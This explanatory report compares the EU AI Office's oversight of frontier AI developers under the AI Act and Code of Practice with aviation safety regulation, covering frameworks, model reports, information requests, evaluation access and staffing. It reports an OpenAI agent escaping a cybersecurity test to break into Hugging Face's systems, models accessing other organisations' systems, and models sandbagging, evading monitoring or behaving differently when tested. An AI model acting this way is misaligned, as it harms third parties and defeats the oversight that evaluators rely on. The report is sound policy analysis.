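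Supporters of SMS can fairly argue that the Boeing case is not evidence against it, because the company's system was unfinished. The NTSB takes this view, and expects a complete SMS with proper FAA oversight to help Boeing manage human error. The record is also selective, because investigators write reports about accidents that happened, not those an SMS prevented. But the FAA had accepted the unfinished system and given it a clean audit, so the public could not learn from either the acceptance or the audit how well the system worked.

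### System audits and direct inspection

When Canada adopted SMS, its supporters expected that regulators could eventually concentrate on how a company manages safety. An authority with a fixed number of inspectors may then spend less time inspecting aircraft and observing crews. *When Safety Management Systems Fail*, a feature in the helicopter industry magazine *Vertical*, questions whether SMS always helps in practice. It opens with the 2013 crash of a Buffalo Airways DC-3 after an engine fire on departure from Yellowknife, Canada, in which no one was injured.

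At Boeing, inspecting aircraft and auditing the SMS revealed different problems. FAA staff who inspected finished aircraft collected the figures that showed quality getting worse, which the 2021 SMS audit had given no reason to expect. But only someone who studied the SMS could discover that Boeing kept its production faults out of it. An authority that gives up either kind of check therefore loses information that the other cannot provide.

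In December 2020, the FAA could see that Boeing's procedures were "present", to use EASA's grade, and that the company had begun to use them. As with a newly certified airline, the FAA could not tell whether they were "effective" until they had been in use for some time, and it checked only once, after six months.

A more useful audit would have started from a known problem. By June 2021, Boeing and the FAA already had records of several years of trouble with the removal instruction. An auditor could have asked to see how Boeing had handled this under its SMS, and would probably have found no risk assessment, since Boeing didn't begin one until 2023.

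The AI Office could apply the same test to a developer that has used its Framework for some time. For example, it could pick a safeguard that users have repeatedly bypassed and ask the developer for every risk assessment and decision that followed.

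## What does the AI Office do with the frameworks and model reports it receives?

The AI Office does not formally accept or reject the Frameworks and Model Reports that developers send it. Its staff can read them and ask questions, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand answers. A developer can still release its model without hearing back. Between August and November 2026, the Commission sent formal questions to more than 30 companies, then more specific ones to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

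### How the documents reach the AI Office

Developers must submit their documents through EU SEND, a European Commission platform designed to keep them confidential. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers also use EU SEND to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, ask it to reconsider that classification and report serious incidents.

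An example shows how the deadlines fit together. Suppose a developer that has signed the Code notifies the Commission on 4 January 2027 that its next model will pass the computing threshold, and plans to release the model on 1 March. Under the Code that Samwald and colleagues drafted, it would face these dates:

| Latest date | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Approve its Framework internally |
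| 8 February | Give the AI Office the Framework |
| 1 March | Give the AI Office the Model Report, or an interim version |
| 22 March | Send the full Model Report, if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and it used the extra time |
| September | Send an updated Model Report, if the model is still among the developer's most capable |

The three extra weeks for the Model Report can limit what the AI Office knows when the model comes out. In the interim version, the developer has to justify its decision to release the model and describe any developments that change the wider risks, such as a new training method. It does not have to include its evaluation results or outside evaluators' reports. Until 22 March, the AI Office could therefore have the developer's conclusion but not the supporting evidence, while the public was already using the model.

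The AI Office receives the Framework unredacted. The developer may leave information out of the Model Report only if national security law requires it, which might apply to tests involving classified information about weapons. The published summaries can be much less detailed, because the developer may remove sensitive commercial information and details whose publication would weaken its safeguards. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of what the AI Office has received.

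Developers provide some information only when the AI Office asks for it, including a detailed description of the model's architecture and a record of the key decisions about risk. The AI Office can also request many more random samples from an evaluation than the five in the report. Reviewers can therefore follow up on puzzling results, but the Code sets no deadline for reviewing the report.

After that, the developer has to keep both documents current. It must send the AI Office any new version within five business days of approving it, and explain in a changelog what changed and why. It may also have to update the Model Report after a serious incident, or if a new testing method casts doubt on the earlier results.

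### Does any step amount to acceptance?

Samwald and colleagues use "acceptance" to mean the developer's own decision that its model's risks are acceptable. The developer must state in its Framework whether and how governments or other outsiders influence that decision. It could apparently state that they have no influence.

When a Model Report is due, the only judgement the AI Office has to make under the Code is whether a developer that wants extra time is acting in good faith. This judgement does not cover the quality of the report.

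The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are not legally binding, but the Commission says they will guide its enforcement. According to its summary of the guidelines, providers were to collaborate informally with the AI Office's technical staff, who would help them comply, in the year before enforcement began. DLA Piper adds that the guidelines encourage providers who expect difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when they intend to comply. The Commission's summary does not mention the AI Office approving Frameworks.

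The one official endorsement applies to the Code as a whole. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which brings together representatives of the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance with the Act. They did not judge whether OpenAI's or Google's Framework carries out the Code's commitments well.

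The adequacy decision closely resembles EASA's publication of an "acceptable means of compliance." An airline may use such a method, but the national authority still examines that airline before certifying it. The AI regime has no equivalent of this examination.

### What signing changes

A developer that has signed the Code sends the AI Office its Framework and Model Reports, while one that has not signed sends a report on how it intends to comply with the Act. The AI Office offers support to both, but "especially" to signatories. The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. They can use it to discuss with the regulator what a vague word such as "appropriate" should mean in practice.

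The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and will have to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list, so if it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it will have to persuade the AI Office that its own methods comply with the Act.

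It is less clear how much legal protection signing the Code gives. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes signing as a way to create a presumption of compliance, but the drafters state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories can still receive formal questions, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

### The first requests for information

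A request for information is the Commission's formal demand for documents or answers under Article 91 of the Act. It can lead to stronger measures, including the Commission evaluating a model itself.

Sources disagree about when the Commission sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August 2026, while a legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received them. Mätzler's firm also represents model providers in their dealings with the AI Office, so he is well placed to know.

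The requests fell into two sets, which the Mondaq briefing describes as follows.

| | Safety and security | Transparency and copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Companies the Commission did not name, including developers of some of the most advanced models | More than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office |
| Subjects | Protection of models against physical, human and AI-related risks; testing by independent outsiders; monitoring after release | Compliance with EU copyright rules; a detailed summary of the training data |

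It is unclear how many companies received the safety questions. Borak writes that "more than 30" companies received requests of any kind, whereas the Mondaq briefing gives that figure for the transparency questions alone. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties, and there are few such providers. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs said they had drafted it assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

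The Commission was apparently less likely to send the formal questions in the transparency set to companies that had been talking to the AI Office, whether or not they had signed the Code. This suggests that it gives some weight to informal cooperation.

Some of the safety questions, such as those about outside testing, were about information that a Model Report should already contain. The Commission may have asked them because the reports left gaps, or because the questions concerned models released before August 2025, whose providers have until August 2027 to comply. It may also have wanted to be able to fine companies for misleading answers.

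### Did anyone have to answer a "simple" request?

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could suggest that a reply was optional. According to the Mondaq briefing, companies don't have to answer simple requests about certain AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) that the AI Office supervises directly, but they risk a fine if they reply with incorrect or misleading information.

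The rules for general-purpose models are different. Article 91 allows the Commission to require information from their providers, and according to the briefing, it can fine a provider for ignoring a request. The August letters went to model providers, so on this reading they had to answer, despite the title.

*Hugging-Face-Hack*, an article on the German technology site Hardwareluxx, describes the law differently. It says the Commission distinguishes between simple requests and those made by formal decision, including for model providers. On that reading, a provider might face no penalty until it had ignored a formal decision. The Mondaq reading looks stronger because it rests on the specific articles about models. The developers of the most advanced models have not tested it, since the Commission says they replied.

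### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had accessed other organisations' systems.

Reports in October named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests for information. Until then the Commission had confirmed sending letters but had not named the recipients, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating the two companies. Hardwareluxx, relaying the Euronews report, added that the Commission considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient but had not found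 any breach.

It is unclear whether the October reports described new requests or the August letters. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says that the AI Office sent the requests on the advice of its scientific panel, a group of independent experts that met on 9 October. However, it lists the same subjects as in August, which were safety, external evaluation and monitoring. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later spoke of only one earlier request, on those same subjects.

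On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents. Virkkunen told journalists about them in Lisbon three days later, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Office asked how many incidents had happened, which had taken place in Europe and which models were involved. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which cites the news site Rapporteur, the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their safety and security practices, and about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

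Virkkunen said the AI Office needed to ask because the companies' incident reports did not give it an overall picture and it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

The lack of an overview is partly due to the Code's reporting rules. A signatory must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, stating what happened, whom it harmed and which model was involved. Each report covers one incident or several similar ones, so the AI Office has to compile an overview itself. Companies may also have disagreed with the Commission about which cases they had to report, since lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models that are still in testing.

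These questions had not led to a public outcome by late November. Virkkunen said that the AI Office was analysing the replies to the first request and that a formal investigation was possible. Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market.

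### What each authority knows and has decided

The difference from aviation is clearest when an EU airline's first flight is set beside the first release by a signatory.

| | New airline | Developer that has signed the Code |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority has before the start | The airline's manuals, an assessment of its management system and an audit at its premises | The Framework, possibly for only about a week |
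| What it sees of the real operation | Demonstration flights, or an inspector on an early flight | The developer's account of its own tests, which may arrive after release |
| Who decides that the precautions are good enough | The authority, when it issues the certificate | The developer |
| What the authority has to do next | Audit the airline in cycles of at most 24 months, or 48 in the best cases | Nothing on a fixed date |

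An aviation authority puts its own judgement on record when it issues a certificate. If the airline's system later proves inadequate, people can ask why the authority approved it. The AI Office makes no such commitment when it receives a Framework. It could object to one after a year without comment, and the developer could not claim that the Office had agreed to it.

The AI Office has one advantage over an aviation authority, because it receives a new document for each major model, while the authority has to request or look for much of the comparable evidence. The AI Office can also learn from people outside the developer. Mätzler reports that it has opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. Information from these sources could show that a Model Report is wrong, but only if AI Office staff compare it with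 the report.

### The case for receipt without acceptance

The most practical argument against requiring the AI Office's acceptance is that it would slow developers down. An airline needs one operating certificate, but a developer writes a new Model Report for nearly every major model and updates it when the model changes. If ten developers each released four such models a year, the AI Office would have to decide on 40 reports plus the updates, and each release would wait for its decision. Developers also have to keep improving their safety methods, and they might hesitate to change a Framework if every change needed a new acceptance.

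Supporters of the present arrangement can also argue that accepting Frameworks would give the public false assurance. The FAA accepted Boeing's SMS when the company had only begun to use it. If the AI Office decided on a Framework early, it would also be judging a written plan with little evidence of how it worked.

Receiving a Framework without approving it also leaves the developer responsible for the release. Virkkunen took this view in October, when she said that a company should not put a system on the market if the company itself calls it very dangerous. If a Framework had official approval, its developer could point to that approval after an accident.

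### The case against it

The argument from speed applies much better to Model Reports than to Frameworks. A Framework covers the whole company and normally needs review only once a year. Only 5 to 15 companies are involved, so the AI Office could judge each Framework without delaying any particular model.

The Boeing case is also weaker support than it first appears. The FAA's mistake was to accept an unfinished system and then audit it only once. It would have missed the same problems if it had only received Boeing's documents and paid as little attention afterwards. The case shows that an authority needs to keep checking, whether it starts by accepting a system or only by receiving documents.

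The AI Office can also create false assurance by receiving documents without responding. The Commission tells companies that signing will bring them more "trust", and members of the public may take a company's signature to mean that somebody has examined its precautions. But the AI Office has no deadline for examining those precautions. It received its first formal powers a year after the duties began, and it then used them to ask for information that Frameworks and Model Reports should contain.

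In their letter, the civil society groups make a related criticism. As Uuk summarises it, the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, including how much computing power a company has used and what its evaluations found. Acceptance would not provide that capacity if it only meant that the AI Office read the documents more formally. Aviation authorities can rely on an airline's paperwork to some extent because they also visit the airline and talk to its pilots.

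### Who decides what counts as safe enough?

Even if the AI Office read a report carefully, it would also have difficulty judging it, because the developer wrote the criteria as well as the report. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office enforces the rules using definitions that it has little control over and cannot easily compare. Samwald and colleagues require a developer to justify its criteria, but Lena points out that they leave the developer much discretion over how much to explain and what counts as an adequate justification.

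Her first example comes from the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's published report on the model's abilities and safety. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could do dangerous tasks, the model sometimes refused. A refusal could mean that the model was unable to do the task or only that it was unwilling. OpenAI made the cautious choice and counted refusals as successes, which makes the model look more capable. Another company could count them as failures and report a much lower score for a similar model. The AI Office would then have two results that looked comparable but rested on opposite assumptions.

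In the second example, OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's good behaviour as the safeguard. More tests could show how much harder monitoring had become, but they could not settle how much of this loss was acceptable. OpenAI made that decision itself, and the Commission asked about models that are harder to monitor in November, after the release.

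Airlines make similar choices, as the invented airline did when it set its own target for unstable approaches. But the AI Office has far fewer companies to compare and far fewer established rules than an aviation inspector does.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish its own list of the points where developers have to make judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. Each developer would state what it chose at each point and why. The AI Office could then see, for instance, that one company treats refusals differently from all the others, and ask why.

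Martino Lena's proposal would leave developers free to choose, so it would not give the AI Office a standard for rejecting a Framework. But it would help the Office develop one, because reviewers could see which choices most companies make and which seem hard to defend. The Office could start on the list now, since her examples come from documents that are already public.

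## What may inspectors see and test?

An aviation inspector can compare an airline's paperwork with what its crews do, because the law gives inspectors access to the airline's offices, hangars and aircraft at any time. The European Commission has no equivalent right to visit a company solely because the company develops a general-purpose AI model. However, it can demand access to the model and can examine it more deeply than an inspector could examine an aircraft in service.

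### Access to an airline

The UK CAA's *ORO.GEN.140 Access*, the British version of an EU rule, requires airlines and other aircraft operators to give anyone authorised by the authority access "at any time" to any facility, aircraft, document, data or procedure relevant to their activity. This includes contracted-out work, so an airline that pays another company to maintain its aircraft must make sure inspectors can see that work too. The same duty applies to operators that only had to file a declaration, such as a company with its own business jet.

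*Article 3 Oversight capabilities* (2012), part of the EU's air operations regulation as first adopted, requires member states to give inspectors matching powers to enter premises, operating sites and means of transport, examine and copy records, and ask for an oral explanation on site.

An auditor who interviews the invented airline's pilots about the new tailwind limit learns whether they know it. If the authority asked by letter instead, the safety manager would look up the answer, and the authority would learn only that the limit is in the manual.

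The UK CAA's *ARO.GEN.300 Oversight* also allows inspectors to arrive without notice. An airline that knows when inspectors are coming can complete overdue training records and put its best crews on duty. But arriving without notice helps little if inspectors visit mainly during weekday day shifts, as the FAA's did at Boeing.

Inspectors may stay on board during commercial flights, although the commander can keep them out of the cockpit in the interest of safety. An inspector in the cockpit can watch how the crew handles a late descent, but pilots may fly more carefully than usual when they know they are being observed. The airline's flight recordings are a useful check on this because they also cover flights without an inspector on board.

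Authorities can also inspect foreign airlines to some extent. The European Commission's air operations regulation provides for "ramp inspections", in which inspectors at EU airports check aircraft that another state oversees. Inspectors give priority to certain aircraft, including those of non-EU airlines flying to the EU for the first time and those of airlines whose authorisation the EU has limited, or restored after a suspension (Official Journal of the European Union, 2012). A ramp inspection reveals little about how an airline manages safety, but it gives the EU some evidence that does not come from the airline's home authority.

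### What the Commission can ask for in writing

The European Commission's *Article 91*, from its online edition of the AI Act, covers the documentation that the Act requires a provider to draw up and any additional information the Commission needs to assess whether the provider complies. That additional information could include test transcripts or the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. The Commission used this article to ask its questions in August 2026.

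The Commission's request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. The provider then prepares the answer, which its lawyers may send. The provider remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading, but the Commission still receives an account that the company has prepared. An aviation authority would be in the same position if it could only write to an airline's safety manager.

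### When the Commission may evaluate a model

Testing the model would let the Commission check that account. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on two grounds, in both cases after consulting the AI Board:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a formal alert from the scientific panel.

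On the first ground, the Office can test only after it has asked for information and found the answers inadequate, so a provider could delay testing by answering in part. The second ground applies only to models with systemic risk, but it does not depend on an earlier request. The words "in particular" suggest that the Office could also act on this ground without an alert.

Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and procedures. Even without one, the provider knows that an evaluation is coming, because the request must give reasons and a period for providing access.

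An aviation inspector does not need such grounds. Supporters of the conditions can argue that testing a model may expose a company's most valuable secrets, while a routine audit of an airline rarely does. But the conditions make it difficult to evaluate a model before release. The Model Report may arrive only on the day of release, so an evaluation prompted by gaps in it would begin when the public was already using the model. The dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing makes evaluation before release harder still.

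### From an API to employee-level access

Most outsiders test a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive its answers while the model stays on the developer's servers. Under Article 92(3), the Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, is much more specific. Article 2 lists the kinds of access that the Commission may request, as long as they suit the purpose of the evaluation:

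- an API;
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define but which presumably means the developer's own tools;
- the source code;
- the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, which anyone with suitable computers could use to run a copy;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction, for instance to alter what an agent has stored about its task and see what it does next.

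The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and the list of access it may request is not exhaustive. The provider must not impose technical or other limits that materially impede the evaluation. It must grant access without undue delay and within the Commission's time limit, although it can ask for an extension if it gives reasons.

The Commission may also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which can decide whether an evaluation is practical. Suppose the AI Office wants to give an agent 500 tasks, with 20 attempts at each because results vary. At half an hour per attempt, the 10,000 attempts would take 5,000 hours if run one after another. The test would take almost six weeks if the provider allowed only five attempts at a time, but about two days if it allowed 100.

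Article 92(3) does not mention weights or hosting infrastructure, so a provider might object that an implementing regulation cannot add them, because it can only set out how the Commission uses its existing powers. The Commission could reply that "further appropriate technical means" is open-ended and that source code is only an example. The Commission's reading seems stronger, because source code is already among the most sensitive things a developer owns. A provider would probably do better to argue that a particular evaluation did not need the weights, since the access has to suit the purpose.

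Uuk (2026) welcomed the detailed list in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He expected the list to reduce the risk of long legal battles over access.

### Switching off the developer's logs

A developer normally records who uses its systems and what they do. The Commission may require the developer to switch off any logging that could track the evaluation, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the tests. Uuk supports this because a developer that could see the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. An airline could similarly prepare if it knew in advance which flight an inspector planned to join.

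However, logs also protect the developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends several safeguards for outside access, including records of who connected to a server and what they did there. If somebody stole the weights during an evaluation without logs, the developer might be unable to trace the theft. The Commission could reduce this risk by keeping its own log and letting the developer see it after the tests, but the implementing regulation does not require this.

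A model can still recognise a test when the logs are switched off. Uuk notes that models may perform differently when they detect an evaluation. Aviation inspectors in the cockpit have a similar problem, because the crew can see them.

### Why evaluators want more than an API

The Code of Practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term precisely. Charnock and colleagues therefore surveyed the access developers had provided and what researchers had done with models whose weights are public. They distinguish three levels of access to a model.

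| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Obvious dangerous abilities and weak safeguards |
| Grey-box | Also see the probability of each possible next word, retrain the model on chosen data and read the safety filters' responses | Rare behaviour, and abilities that safety training has hidden |
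| White-box | Also examine and change the model's internal calculations, and test the safety filters separately | Behaviour that prompts alone fail to trigger |

An evaluator who can read the probabilities a model assigns to words can directly calculate the risk that it will give a specific wording of a short dangerous answer, even if that answer is too rare to show up in ordinary testing. Suppose a model gives such an answer once in every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. If the public asks a million times, the answer will appear about 100 times. Calculating the risk is much harder for long answers, which the model could phrase in countless ways.

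Retraining the model lets evaluators examine a different problem. Safety training may teach a model to refuse a request without removing the knowledge needed to answer it. A thief who obtained the weights, or a customer whom the developer allowed to retrain the model, could undo the refusals. An evaluator who has tested only the refusing model cannot tell how dangerous it would be without them.

White-box access is most useful when the model's answers may be misleading. Models can "sandbag", or deliberately perform worse on a test than they are able to. Uuk cites the research organisation METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 and warned that its evaluation was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". By examining the model's internal calculations, researchers hope to detect signs of an ability that the answers do not show.

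The evidence for this last method is limited. According to Charnock and colleagues, it comes from models with public weights, and as of January 2026 outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed commercial model. Their argument for deeper access also concerns only one part of an evaluation. Evaluators need information too, such as the developer's instructions to the model and the developer's own test results, or a poor score may be impossible to interpret. More information cannot replace deeper access, however, because a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour is very hard to find from answers alone, even for someone who has seen all the training data.

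The authors combine these elements into three access levels, each of which they match to a standard in the Code:

- **Level 1**, black-box access and basic information, is in their view the minimum the Code allows. It might suit a minor update.
- **Level 2**, grey-box access and fuller information about the developer's tests and deployment settings, might suit a model with much greater abilities than its predecessor. They think that leading developers could provide it now.
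- **Level 3**, white-box access and comprehensive information, might suit a model whose release depends on the result.

They based the levels on public information about what developers provide, and acknowledge that others could read the Code differently. The levels were meant for evaluators who have the developer's cooperation. If the Commission made full use of Article 2, it could go beyond even the third level, because an evaluator can have white-box access without holding the weights. A developer can provide that access through a special API or on its own premises.

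That would often be the safer choice for the Commission as well. Even an evaluator who sees only a model's output probabilities may work out details of its design, and one who tests the safeguards learns how to defeat them. Losing a copy of the weights would be more dangerous than leaking either kind of information. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and access only to what the evaluator's role requires.

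### Versions without safeguards

Evaluators also want to test the model without its safeguards. A developer may have a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and may be able to switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Charnock and colleagues count both kinds of access as black-box, because the evaluator still sees only the model's answers.

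In the previous section's example, OpenAI had to decide how to count GPT-6 Astra's refusals in tests of dangerous abilities. A helpful-only version would refuse far less often, so the counting method would affect the score much less. The evaluator would also need the ordinary version to test how well the safeguards work.

Uuk asked the Commission to state explicitly that its access covers both versions, but Article 2 of the final regulation does not state this. The Commission could probably still obtain a helpful-only version if the developer's employees use one, because it may request the same access they have. If no such version exists, the Commission's evaluators could try to remove the safeguards themselves with access to the weights, but this would take much more time and skill.

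Developers that have signed the Code would find it hard to object in principle. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as already requiring signatories to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning, for monitoring after release.

### How long an evaluation lasts

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A week is enough to try known tests and obvious prompts, but it rarely leaves time to design a new test or to find out whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the testing software broke.

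Uuk recommended that the implementing regulation link the length of an evaluation to the model's complexity and risk, and let the Commission extend it. The final text lets the Commission decide the length in each case. This gives the Commission more freedom than an evaluator whose time depends on the developer's release schedule, but it also leaves providers less certain how long they must keep an old version available.

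### Premises, staff and surprise visits

Articles 91 and 92 do not give the Commission a right to enter a provider's premises or question its employees, and the implementing regulation does not add one. The Commission also cannot start an evaluation unannounced. These limits concern its powers over general-purpose models, and the Act has separate rules for finished AI systems.

The one uncertain point is "access to the infrastructure used for hosting" the model. The Commission could specify that its evaluators will work at a terminal in the developer's offices, perhaps because the weights are too sensitive to move. The developer would then have to let them in. The regulation would entitle them to test the model there, but not to search the building or interview people.

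The Commission has a right of entry under some other EU laws. The Digital Markets Act, reproduced in part online in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 - 43)*, regulates the largest online platforms. It allows Commission officials to enter a company's premises, land and means of transport, examine and copy its books and records, and require explanations. EU lawmakers could therefore have given the Commission a similar power over providers of AI models.

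The table compares its powers over a model provider with those of an aviation authority.

| | Airline in the EU or UK | Provider of a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| When the authority may demand access | At any time, to check compliance | For documents, on a reasoned request; for the model, on either of the two grounds in Article 92 |
| Records | Inspectors may examine and copy them on site | The provider sends what the Commission requests |
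| Premises | Inspectors may enter | No right of entry |
| Staff | Inspectors may ask for an oral explanation on site | The provider answers, possibly through lawyers |
| Unannounced checks | Yes | No |
| The product in use | Inspectors may board aircraft and stay on board in flight | Up to the access that employees have, or more, including weights and system state |
| Contractors | The airline must open contracted work to inspectors | The provider must arrange access to the infrastructure that hosts the model |

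The best argument for the Commission's narrower powers is that most of the evidence about a model is digital. An inspector has to travel to see how a crew lands in a valley, and sees only one landing on each flight. An evaluator in Brussels can put a model in the same situation 1,000 times, then change one detail and repeat the test. The Commission can also send written requests for emails and minutes, and fine a provider for misleading answers.

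The Act regulates more than the model's behaviour. Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model's physical infrastructure, and inspectors cannot find out who can enter the server room by testing the model through an API. Documents can show that a developer has put someone in charge of monitoring risk, as the Code requires, but colleagues are more likely to know whether anyone listened to that person's last objection to a release.

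Investigators who interviewed staff on Boeing's production line learned that the SMS the FAA had accepted meant little to them. The AI Office could ask to speak to a developer's engineers during a structured dialogue, but under Article 92 it cannot choose which engineers attend or compel them to answer. It can hear from employees without the company's help through its whistleblower channel, but only from those who decide to come forward.

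## Who does the inspecting, and are there enough of them?

About 40 people work in the AI Office's safety unit, which oversees roughly ten companies with the most advanced models. The staff can probably read every Framework and Model Report carefully, but they would struggle to test each new model in depth without outside help. That help is hard to find because the people best qualified to test these models often work for the developers or take contracts from them. Aviation authorities also recruit from industry, but they have far more pilots and mechanics to choose from.

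### How many people the AI Office has

The AI Office does much more than supervise developers. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, two of which, "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety", enforce the Act. The other four deal with subjects such as robotics, health and innovation policy.

In September 2025 the whole Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year (Transformer, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*). It missed that target. In June 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

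Other counts differ slightly. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 in the two enforcement units together. That leaves about 30 people in the regulation unit. They cannot spend all their time on models, because the Office also supervises some finished products, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model.

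In late July 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described a 38-person expansion of the Office, probably referring to jobs that the Commission was advertising but had not yet filled. The Commission expects about 40 contract posts in the two enforcement units during 2027 (European Commission, *Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). The number depends on the EU budget, and the Commission may postpone or cancel the recruitment.

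Politicians have complained about the Office's size since it opened. In December 2024 an article in the European Business Review cited a promise of 80 extra staff to implement the Act, and objected that the Office seemed to be spreading its people over unrelated tasks. In May 2026, according to The Next Web, five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission that the Office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks".

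### Pay, passports and slow hiring

The Office's salaries are good by most standards. *The AI Office is hiring*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives examples from the 2024 call for technology specialists, which required a master's degree and a year of technical experience. A specialist with more than five years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner and no children would take home about €4,670 a month.

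AI developers pay far more than the AI Office. Transformer reported that the Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with little tax to pay, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. An engineer earning $1 million would take a pay cut of nearly 90%, before tax, to join the Office at the top of its range.

Besides money, hiring rules and short contracts make it hard to recruit and keep evaluators. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a recruitment test. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The contracts that the Commission advertised in 2026 last one year at first and six years at most, so an evaluator who spends years learning how developers work may then have to leave.

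The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs and has paid above usual civil service rates. By August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, and at least two people had left the AI Office to join it. The institute started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office. However, it has no law to enforce, so its staff can concentrate on research, whereas AI Office staff also handle complaints, legal questions and correspondence with companies.

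Some experts have chosen Brussels anyway, and the safety unit's early recruits included researchers from Google, the University of Oxford and the British institute. But the Office took more than a year and a half to fill its most senior scientific post, lead scientific adviser. Applications closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, only in summer 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, he will support its work on testing and evaluating models. The Office therefore spent the first year of the developers' duties without the adviser it had wanted.

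### Experts from outside

The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, it can find them in several ways:

- It can publish a call for applications and keep the successful candidates on a standing list, from which it can later choose without a new selection.
- It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.
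- It can use the EU's ordinary procedures for buying services.

The panel's 60 members are not AI Office staff, and counting them as 60 extra inspectors would greatly exaggerate the Office's capacity.

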